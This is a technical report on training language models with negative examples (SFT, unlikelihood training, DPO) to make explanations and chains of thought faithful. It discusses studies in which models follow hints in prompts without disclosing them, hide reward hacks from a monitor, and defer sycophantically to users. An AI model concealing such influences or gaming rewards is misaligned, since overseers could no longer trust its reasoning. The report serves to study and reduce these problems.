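The cause may be different from the one Schulman described. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't. On other facts that it had reliably recalled, its accuracy peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points. When they left out the 8,000 facts it couldn't recall, accuracy stayed near 96%.

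If the model was picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, the content of the new facts should not matter. Kaplan and colleagues therefore invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names blended real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. After the model was trained on a million such facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were blends, but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers.

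They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a blended name with random characters. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for full blends, 7.2 and 3.8 for the intermediate names, and 2.1 for pure identifiers. The loss was larger for the kinds of names that the model represented more like real cities. Learning that a blended name such as Bergadena is in Greece apparently disturbs what the model has stored about real cities such as Milan.

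This is good evidence that interference between similar facts causes much of the forgetting. But it counts wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Schulman's claim is about whether the model guesses at questions it could never answer. The experiment by Kang and colleagues is more relevant to that claim, and it supports Schulman.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights may add the missing fact, so that "Solo" is no longer a guess. The Qwen model did eventually learn about 95% of the new facts, but it learned them late, so for much of training it was being trained to give answers it did not yet know. The second objection was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had reported fewer hallucinations after SFT than in either the original model or the versions trained with RL. Another reader replied that the advantage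 over RL was small and held only for the largest model. Even so, the result suggests that imitation's other effects can outweigh whatever it teaches about guessing.

### From knowledge to explanations

An expert who explains why an answer is right doesn't know why the model chose it. If the model chose B because the user seemed to prefer B, and the expert's explanation cites chemistry, training the model to copy that explanation teaches it to cite chemistry when it is deferring to the user.

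Explanations are in one way the harder case, because a memorized explanation is false if it doesn't describe how the model decided. Goldberg could call memorizing "Solo" harmless because it is the right answer whoever gives it.

But training can also make an explanation copied from an expert true of the model, because the same weights produce the explanation and the answer. A model that learns to reason as the expert does, and bases its answers on that reasoning, answers for the same reasons as the expert. This is more plausible for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can influence it, than for an explanation that follows the answer.

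If training changes how the model decides, it can also make accurate explanations inaccurate. Cheah and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded a model for mentioning inserted words that had changed its answer. They identified these words once, using the original model, and kept the same labels throughout training. As the model changes, a word that used to flip its answer may stop doing so.

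Suppose that 50 of 100 inserted words changed the original model's answers, and that the trained model mentions exactly those 50. Measured against the original model's labels, the correlation between influence and mention is 1. But if training also changed which words affect the model's answers, so that 10 of the 50 no longer do and 5 of the others now do, the mentions are correct for the trained model in 85 of 100 cases, and the correlation is only 0.70.

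Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far their models' decisions drifted. They warn that some of their reported gain may come from decisions moving toward the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

They conclude that nobody can compute the right explanations once and reuse them across models or training steps, and that RL suits the problem because it can compute its reward from the model's current behavior. But a fixed preference pair of better and worse explanations also becomes outdated as the model changes, just as a fixed good explanation does. The argument therefore supports using fresh evidence about the learner and has little to do with whether training includes bad examples.

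The argument from knowledge also assumes that the model has access to the relevant facts about itself. Schulman thinks models can estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. It is less obvious whether they can tell what influenced an answer. To test this, Cheah and colleagues used SFT to train two eight-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked if an inserted word or phrase had changed their decision. On new examples, the correlation between their answers and the truth rose from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.66.

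When the same models had to explain their decisions, they often still wrote that the word had no effect. Cheah and colleagues summarize this as SFT teaching detection but not disclosure. But the training examples contained only yes and no, so the models had never seen a disclosure to copy. The result shows that the training failed to transfer from one format to another, but it doesn't show whether a model could learn disclosure from examples.

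### Bringing the answers into line with the explanation

Training can make a model's explanation and its answer agree by changing either one. Two of the best-known successes of imitation mainly change the answer.

Chen and colleagues, whose paper supplied the example of sparrows and penguins, proposed explanation-consistency fine-tuning. They gave GPT-4 a question and its explanation, and it generated related questions whose answers follow from the explanation. Anthropic's Claude 2 then answered these questions consistently with the explanation, even if that meant saying that penguins can fly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on such sets of answers and measured how often its answers to related questions matched what its explanations implied.

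Across the four training sets of questions, consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, an average relative gain of 10.0%. On seven sets that the model had not trained on, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, a relative gain of 4.5%. Average accuracy also rose by two to three points, even though some of the training answers could be as false as the one about penguins. But accuracy fell on three of the seven unseen sets.

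One test question asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*. The model gave essentially the same explanation before and after training, that the films came out in 2015 and 2014. But its consistency on related questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because after training it answered them in line with those dates. In another case, training removed the overgeneralized reason that television shows usually end after three seasons.

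The learner wrote none of the examples in the main experiment. When Llama-2-13B wrote its own training data for one set of questions, its consistency on those questions rose by 4.4%, less than half the gain in the main experiment, and its accuracy fell by 5.4%. Examples written by others can teach this property because the texts alone show whether they are consistent with each other. A model can learn to answer the penguin question in line with its stated rule, whether or not that rule led it to its answer about sparrows.

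Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used the learner's own reasoning instead. They aimed to reduce reasoning that changes to fit a hint in the prompt. When asked how an oil spill affects plants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 argued that oil reduces the available nutrients. When the prompt hinted at the opposite answer, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients, without mentioning the hint.

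The researchers recorded the model's reasoning on a question without a hint. They then added a hint toward a randomly chosen answer and trained the model to produce the original reasoning anyway. This didn't require checking whether the reasoning was correct. They used 10,000 such examples, plus 10,000 general instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on its own reasoning with no hints in the prompts.

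The tests measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. For the kind of hint used in training, where the user suggests an answer, this difference fell from 23% to 3%, compared with 16% for the control. Across eight other kinds of bias, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, compared with 38% for the control. All the tests used question sets the model had not trained on.

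| Bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order in which the options appear | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Order may be hard to correct because it adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

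The small effect of the control has a mathematical explanation. If a model samples texts y for a prompt x and then copies all of them, its average SFT gradient at the start is zero:

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on its own samples, the gradients from different samples cancel on average because the probabilities always add up to one. A finite batch still changes the weights somewhat, as do the added instructions. When the training prompt contains a hint, the gradients no longer cancel, because the texts come from the model's distribution without the hint and training changes its distribution with the hint. The loss then includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, which is the difference in behavior that Chua and colleagues wanted to remove.

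Training didn't make the model mention hints more often. In a manual check, the original GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the answers that followed it, and the trained model in none. Its explanations became more faithful because the hints they left out now had less influence on its answers.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four of Google's Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared examples that each model had just written with older ones that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues. Both sets demonstrate the same resistance to a user's wrong suggestion. The fresh examples gave better results on every model, except for a tie on resisting suggestions for the smallest one. This seems to directly support using the learner's own outputs, but GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model, so the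 older examples may have done worse only because their reasoning was poorer.

Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, with the model's reply to the plain question as the chosen output and its reply to the hinted question as the rejected one. This worked extremely well on the smallest Gemma model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model, it did worst of all the methods, so adding a negative example was worse than imitating the good reply alone.

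### Bringing the explanation into line with the answers

The opposite approach leaves the influence in place and trains the model to report it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this with verbalization fine-tuning. The method targets reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through an unintended shortcut, such as following a hint to a wrong answer that the scoring system accepts. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), Turpin and colleagues find chains of thought in which a hint influenced the model but a monitor missed it, use a language model to rewrite them so that they mention the hint, and then run SFT on the rewritten versions.

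Matthew Siegel's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a post for the data company Scale AI, gives the main result as a rise in disclosure from 11% to 94%. Both figures were measured after a later stage of RL that rewarded following hints, and the 11% is for a model that skipped verbalization fine-tuning. Imitation raised disclosure from 8% to a little over 40%, and the rest of the increase came during RL, so the 94% figure overstates what imitation achieved by itself.

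Verbalization fine-tuning still had a large effect after RL. Undisclosed reward hacks made up 6% of responses from the model with this fine-tuning, 88% from the model without it, and 99% from a model that had first learned to resist hints. Removing an influence makes an explanation accurate only while the influence is absent, and here RL brought it back.

Hint-following is convenient to study because the researchers know the hidden factor. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to decisions with several factors by setting each factor's weight themselves. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as condos, loans and vacations according to randomly generated preferences about each option's attributes.

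Suppose a model should give natural light three times the weight of quiet. Condo A scores 6 for light and 4 for quiet, and condo B scores 4 and 9. The model should choose A, because 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 and 3 × 4 + 9 = 21. A copy with equal weights would choose B, by 13 to 10. "Light matters three times as much as quiet" is therefore an accurate self-report from the first model and a false one from the copy. The researchers know this because they set the weights.

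The models reported their weights accurately even after training only on choices. Fine-tuning on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including for decisions whose weights the researchers had not set. Hase and Potts point out that this approach needs the true preferences as training data, which developers lack for most decisions. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a LessWrong post, adds that reporting the weight of one factor is much simpler than describing a whole sequence of computations.

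Belinda Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their labels from measurements of the model. Standard interpretability techniques can estimate what an internal feature represents, how changing an activation alters the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. The researchers turned these measurements into tens of thousands of written explanations and fine-tuned models to produce them. The models could then describe, with some success, features and inputs not in the training data.

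A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that the training examples taught the model to use information it already had about its own workings. But a model trained this way will also learn to reproduce any errors made by the techniques used to produce the labels.

### What the successful examples have in common

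In nearly all these cases, researchers first measured or set the learner's behavior and then wrote examples to match. Kang and colleagues tested what the model knew, Chua and colleagues recorded its reasoning on prompts without a hint, and Plunkett and colleagues set its preferences. Chen and colleagues could use examples from outside authors because they were teaching agreement between texts, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

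Schulman and Goldberg's argument therefore holds when a model copies an expert who knows nothing about it. It does not rule out teaching faithfulness by imitation, because it applies to the source of the examples, not to the SFT loss. The same loss taught Llama-2-7B to guess or to abstain, depending on where "I don't know" appeared in the training data. None of these cases required negative examples, but they may still help. Hase and Potts's method, which uses them, produced a larger improvement than verbalization fine-tuning.

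Dependence on the learner also cannot explain the result that opened the report. Admoni and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own explanations, which they had chosen by measuring that model's attributions. These examples met the condition that the successful ones share, but imitating them still made the model less consistent.

The size of the contrast may explain the difference. A chain of thought that admits to following a hint, or ignores the hint altogether, is clearly different from what the model would otherwise have written. But the best of several explanations sampled from the model for the same prompt may differ from the rest by only a few words. Training on all the samples would teach the model nothing on average, so anything it learns must come from the selection. If the selected explanations are barely distinguishable from the others, SFT can teach the model little.

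## What does unlikelihood training do to a bad explanation?

Unlikelihood training penalizes bad examples directly. Welleck and colleagues designed it to reduce repetition. When their original model always picked its most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model had learned from ordinary human writing, so good examples alone had not removed this fault.

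The penalty for a bad token to which the model gives probability p is

U = −log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood penalty for a bad token is zero if the model gives the token no probability, 0.36 at a probability of 0.3, and 4.6 at 0.99. Welleck and colleagues added this penalty to the SFT loss, weighted by a constant. In one version, every token that had already occurred in the passage counted as bad, unless it was the correct next token. This version needs no labels, but it also penalizes common words, which recur in normal text. In another version, the model wrote a continuation and the penalty applied to tokens inside repeated sequences. Fine-tuning on these continuations substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates.

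### How hard the penalty pushes

The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so

∇U = ∇p / (1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)] ∇log p

SFT moves the model's weights along ∇log p to make a token more likely. Unlikelihood training moves them in the opposite direction and multiplies the step by p/(1 − p). This multiplier is 0.43 for a bad token with a probability of 0.3, and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01.

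This weight grows without limit as p approaches 1, but the training step stays bounded. The gradient of log p with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p, which cancels the denominator, so with a learning rate of 1, a step lowers the score by exactly p. The step therefore shrinks as a bad token becomes rare. Reversing the SFT update would instead lower the score by 1 − p, which is largest for tokens that the model almost never writes.

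The scores of all other tokens rise. For a token k with probability pₖ, the rise is

p × pₖ / (1 − p)

These rises add up to p, and each token's share is proportional to its current probability. In the earlier example, "breeze" had a probability of 0.8, and "wind" and the wrong word "calm" had 0.1 each. Copying "wind" raised "calm" to 0.13. One penalty step on "calm" instead lowers it to 0.085 and raises "breeze" to 0.82.

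That worked out well because the model's favorite word was a good one. Suppose its two favorites are both wrong, with "calm" at 0.5 and "still" at 0.4, and the right word, "wind", has only 0.1. One step of size 1 then gives these probabilities:

| | Before | Copy "wind" | Penalize "calm" | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "calm" (wrong, marked) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| "still" (wrong, unmarked) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
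| "wind" (right) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The penalty alone lowers the probability of "calm" by 0.20, and nearly all of that probability moves to "still". Adding the penalty to imitation makes "calm" much less likely but "wind" only slightly more likely, and "still" ends up more likely than it was before training. If a model's second choice is another inconsistent explanation, penalizing its first choice does little good unless training also penalizes the second.

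### Contradictions in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the penalty to contradiction, which is a relation between two texts, whereas repetition is visible in one. They used pairs of sentences from conversations, labeled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They trained a chatbot to imitate the compatible replies and penalized every token of about 110,000 contradictory ones.

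The effect was measured in perplexity, which is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability the model gives each token, so less likely text has a higher perplexity. Before this training, contradictions had a lower perplexity (12.5) than neutral replies (36.7), probably because they repeat many words from the sentence they contradict. The chatbot gave the neutral reply a higher probability than the contradiction in only 18% of comparisons.

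Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, and the chatbot ranked the neutral reply higher in 78% of cases. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was smaller with whole dialogues as context. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the chatbot ranked the neutral reply higher in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%.

One pair of examples shows that the chatbot had learned more than a list of bad sentences. After training, the reply "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 when it followed a speaker saying they did not like running, and 3.1 when it followed a speaker saying they did. Before training, the two values were 25.5 and 26.2, so the chatbot had hardly distinguished the two situations.

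The baseline chatbot never trained on the compatible sentence pairs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra good examples. The perplexities suggest that the penalty caused most of the change in the two-sentence test, because compatible replies became slightly less likely while contradictions became about twenty times less likely per token. Imitating the compatible replies should have made them more likely. But Li and colleagues measured the probability the chatbot assigned to sentences they supplied, not how often it contradicted itself in its own replies. The chatbot was also small by later standards, and a contradiction between two sentences is much easier to label than an unfaithful explanation.

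### From one token to a whole explanation

Li and colleagues penalized each token separately. It might seem more natural to penalize an explanation as a whole, since it is often the whole that is inconsistent and no single word is to blame. But the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. For an explanation of 100 tokens that average 0.5 each, this is

0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

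The weight p/(1 − p) is then also about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the penalty has almost no effect. SFT doesn't have this problem because its loss is the logarithm of the product, which turns into a sum over tokens, and its weight is always 1. Multiplying the penalty by a larger constant is not a good remedy, since an explanation ten tokens shorter would get about a thousand times the weight.

One solution is to add up a separate penalty for each token, as Li and colleagues did. Another is to correct for length by replacing the text's probability P with the geometric mean over its T tokens, p̄ = P^(1/T). The gradient becomes

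[p̄ / (1 − p̄)] × (1/T) ∇log P

In the example, p̄ is 0.5, so the weight is 1 and the penalty is as strong as SFT on the same text with the loss averaged over tokens.

Both solutions penalize words that the bad explanation shares with good ones. Suppose a good and a bad explanation begin with the same token, and the penalty has a strength of λ relative to imitation. The part of the token-by-token loss that concerns this token is

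−log p − λ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). At a strength of 0.4, that is 0.71. Even if every acceptable explanation starts with this token, training pushes the model to start with something else 29% of the time. The effect is milder when bad examples are scarce. With one for every five good ones, the best value is 0.93.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In February 2026 Hase and Potts used an unlikelihood penalty to make chains of thought more faithful. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue, a piece of text that points to one of two possible answers. A cue might be a statement that a Stanford professor favors option B, or a code comment that marks an option as correct. The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

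The model answers both prompts. A second language model, the simulator, then reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. Reasoning can fail this test if it leaves out the cue's influence or describes an influence the cue did not have.

When the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning while keeping the answer. Hase and Potts instruct it to argue for the answer the model gave without the cue, then state that the cue changed its answer. It has ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. The successful rewrite becomes a positive example, and the original reasoning becomes a negative one. They repeat the process for up to six rounds, with new reasoning from the model each time.

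One question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply asserted that answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, wrote that the comment seemed physically wrong, and chose the marked answer anyway. The answer is still wrong, but a reader can now tell that the model would have answered correctly without the comment.

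CST does not try to stop the model from following cues. Hase and Potts chose the weights of the training examples partly to keep the cues' influence steady, because rewarding admissions too heavily also rewards the model for being swayed. For good reasoning r⁺ with answer y⁺ and bad reasoning r⁻ with answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm stable. The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning determines whether the prediction is right. Training also includes the model's answers to prompts without cues as positive examples, so that these answers change little.

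If p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) is read literally as the probability of a whole chain of thought, the penalty should do almost nothing. The model's reasoning averaged 137 words before training, or roughly 180 tokens. Even if the model gave each token a probability of 0.9, the whole text would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. For the weight to reach 0.1, the average probability per token would have to be about 0.987. Hase and Potts do not say whether they apply the penalty token by token or correct for length, and whether the negative term works at all depends on those details.

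They report that penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 gave similar results in early experiments. We would expect this if the penalty were close to zero, because a tenfold increase would still leave it close to zero. It could also happen with a penalty that works, if the bad reasoning becomes rare early in training and the penalty then fades.

### How well it worked

On SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before CST. After CST it detected 87%, and it wrongly reported an influence in 3% of the cases where there was none.

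To combine the two kinds of error, Hase and Potts take the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced answers that the simulator recognizes as such:

G-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

A simulator that always or never reported an influence would score zero. The score for gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. A simulator that saw only the answers improved little, so the gains came from the reasoning rather than from more predictable answers.

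Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective than CST. A prompt describing the simulator's test in detail raised the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, by 11 points, whereas CST raised it by about 36. CST usually lowered accuracy by a point or two, which Hase and Potts think training on correct answers could prevent.

The method worked less well on cues that argue against an answer, for instance by quoting a professor who says that the answer is not B. For Qwen3-235B, the score on these dissuading cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on persuading cues rose from 34% to 72%. The model had both good and bad examples of the behavior and fit them perfectly, but it did not generalize to new questions with the same cues. Hase and Potts point to the trouble that language models have had with negation as a possible cause.

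Other experiments replaced the cues with related questions written by a language model, for example by swapping "most" for "least". These questions are closer to the everyday consistency that the sparrow and penguin example tests. CST improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the five datasets the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU. Training on cues also did not transfer to these questions.

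### Better positive examples or a penalty on bad ones?

The clearest comparison concerns the positive examples. Hase and Potts ran a version of CST without rewriting, which they call pure RL. It sampled eight chains of thought per question, and its positive examples had to come from those samples. Both versions used unfaithful samples as negative examples.

gpt-oss-120b scored 81% with rewriting on cues it had not seen in training, compared with about 67% without it. With rewriting, the model also reached 78% on the training cues in two hours, while pure RL took more than ten. This comparison used the simulator setup that suited pure RL best, and pure RL did much worse with the others.

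The advantage of rewriting is easy to see when good reasoning is rare. If a model admits to following a cue in 5% of its attempts, eight attempts will include an admission only about a third of the time:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

For the other two thirds of questions, training can penalize explanations that conceal the cue but has no example of one that admits using it. The probability removed from one concealing explanation can move to another, just as it moved from "calm" to "still". A rewrite that admits using the cue gives training an example to copy. Rewrites also control the style of the reasoning. Its length stayed at about 133 words with rewrites, while pure RL lengthened it to 187.

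The comparison with verbalization fine-tuning, which has no negative examples, is harder to interpret. On MMLU, that method raised the score by 5 points, while CST raised it by 27, with more detections and fewer false alarms. Much of that gap could come from differences in the positive examples alone, rather than from the penalty. Verbalization fine-tuning makes small edits to existing reasoning and uses a language model to judge whether the text acknowledges the cue. CST argues for the original answer before announcing the change, keeps only rewrites from which the simulator predicts correctly, and includes examples that deny an influence when there was none.

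Hase and Potts ran one version of CST without negative examples, giving every faithful chain of thought a weight of 1 and every unfaithful one a weight of 0. It worked less well than the full method, but it also dropped the extra weight on reasoning that changed the simulator's prediction. That weight matters a lot when most chains of thought are already faithful because the cue had no effect. If 80 of 100 positive examples are of this kind and 20 are admissions that the cue had an influence, the admissions make up 20% of the total weight when all examples count equally. If each admission counts five times, they make up 100 of 180, or 56%. The full method could therefore have done better even if its penalty had no effect. Isolating the penalty's contribution would require a run that keeps the rewrites and the weights and changes only the penalty's coefficient, from 0.4 to zero.

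## How does preference optimization use a pair, and where does the probability go?

A preference pair records only which of two explanations is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on that comparison with a single-term loss that falls as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, it has no separate target for either explanation. Whatever the two explanations share can therefore drop out of the loss, but the better explanation can become much less likely while the loss falls.

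### From preferences to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a simpler way to train on human comparisons. Developers had been first fitting a reward model, which scores outputs, to people's choices, and then using RL to make the language model's outputs score highly.

The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each output y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

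P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73.

The RL stage looks for a model p that earns a high average reward without moving far from a frozen reference model p_ref, usually the model that SFT produced:

maximize: average r(x, y) − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution:

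p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model is a reweighted version of the reference. With β at 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e, or about 2.7. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it requires summing over every possible text.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided that sum by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

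The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The difference in rewards, called the margin, is then

m = β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ]

and the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x) ]

A training step thus combines an SFT step on the chosen text with a reversed SFT step on the rejected text. At the start of training, the weight σ(−m) is 1/2 for every pair because the model and its reference are identical (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

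The weight depends on how much the model has shifted toward the chosen text since training began, not on whether it now favors that text. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected text a log-probability 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than the chosen one. Once training has closed half of that gap, the margin is 1 and the weight has nearly halved, but the rejected text is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction.

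The loss also never reaches a minimum. If people chose y⁺ 73% of the time, a reward difference of 1 would fit their choices exactly. But most datasets label each pair only once, so the preference looks certain and a larger reward difference always fits it better.

### What cancels and what does not

A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If two explanations have the same opening, the terms for that opening are identical and cancel in both the loss and the gradient. In the earlier sailing example, the opening doubled in probability while "wind" rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and "calm" fell from 0.3 to 0.2. The DPO margin is

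β [ log(0.7 / 0.6) − log(0.2 / 0.3) ] = 0.56β

no matter what happens to the opening. The opening's own probability can still drift, because the model uses the same weights everywhere, but the loss gives it no direct push.

Much of the two updates also cancels at the token where the two explanations first differ. Suppose "breeze" has a probability of 0.8, and "wind" and the wrong word "calm" have 0.1 each. An SFT step on "wind" changes the scores of "wind", "calm" and "breeze" by +0.9, −0.1 and −0.8. A reversed step on "calm" changes them by +0.1, −0.9 and +0.8. Together they raise the score of "wind" by 1, lower that of "calm" by 1 and leave the score of "breeze" unchanged. The probabilities become 0.25 for "wind", 0.03 for "calm" and 0.72 for "breeze". The SFT step on "wind" alone would cut "breeze" to 0.52 and raise "calm" to 0.13, so the pair takes much less probability from a good alternative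 that appears in neither text.

After that point the cancellation is no longer exact, even where the words are the same. Suppose the chosen explanation continues "wind fills the sails" and the rejected one "calm fills the sails". Because the preceding words differ, the model might give "sails" a probability of 0.95 in the chosen text and 0.80 in the rejected one. The chosen text then pushes the score of "sails" up by 0.05, and the rejected text pushes it down by 0.20. If the network treats the two contexts almost alike, each push acts on both, so the net effect is about −0.15 and "sails" becomes less likely even in the chosen text. Arka Pal and colleagues described this mechanism in 2024 and found that DPO lowered the probability of chosen texts most on datasets whose pairs differ in only a few words.

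### Building pairs from a model's own explanations

SFT on a model's best explanation also reinforces the topic, tone and format that it shares with the model's other explanations. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* shows that, under the simplifying assumption that log-probabilities are linear in a text's features, the DPO step follows the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected texts. Features the two texts share therefore contribute little to the step, even where the wording differs. This makes DPO suitable for training a property that distinguishes two fluent explanations by only a few words.

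To build their pairs, Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations of each answer and scored them by the rank correlation of attributions. They used the highest-scoring explanation as the chosen text and the lowest-scoring as the rejected text. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. Under cosine similarity, another way to compare attributions, the averages were 0.077 and 0.087, too close to separate good explanations from bad.

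Zhao and Daumé ranked sampled explanations by their PEX scores, took a fixed percentage from the top and the bottom, and paired each top explanation with each bottom one. For instance, taking 20% from each end of 20 samples gives 16 pairs per question.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring explanations widens the contrast, but it also selects for measurement error. If five explanations were equally consistent and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average. These random errors should largely average out over thousands of pairs. But a systematic bias in the score, such as favoring short explanations, would remain, and DPO would teach it along with consistency.

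Separately sampled explanations also tend to diverge early, so the exact cancellation covers only a short shared opening. Editing one phrase of a good explanation would give a pair with more text in common, but the words after the edit would repeat in slightly different contexts, which is where Pal and colleagues found the problem.

### How a good explanation loses probability

Suppose β is 0.1, and during training the chosen text loses 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected text loses 12. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But the chosen text is now about 0.14 (e⁻²) times as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen text had gained 10 nats and the rejected text had not changed.

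*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this fall likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the probability goes to outputs as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The gradient shows when to expect it. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes them in proportion to

chosen: ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋  rejected: g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²

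The gap grows by ‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative. But the chosen text loses probability whenever the overlap g₊·g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖². If ‖g₊‖² is 4, ‖g₋‖² is 9 and the overlap is 5, the chosen text's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected text's by −4.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the chosen text becomes more probable if its gradient is longer than the rejected text's. Developers often run SFT on the chosen texts before DPO, which makes those texts more probable and shrinks their gradients, so the condition is less likely to hold. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) confirmed that longer SFT makes the later fall in probability worse.

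Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long texts or large datasets. They had three models agree or disagree with a statement in a single token, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Some drops were harmless, such as when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 but moved to other spellings of "yes".

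In the "breeze" example, the chosen word could only gain, because training could adjust each word's score separately. A real network computes all the scores from one internal representation. Suppose that representation has a dimension for negativity, on which "Never" is at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The easiest way to favor "No" over "Never" is to reduce negativity. One unit less lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises "Yes" by 1:

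| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
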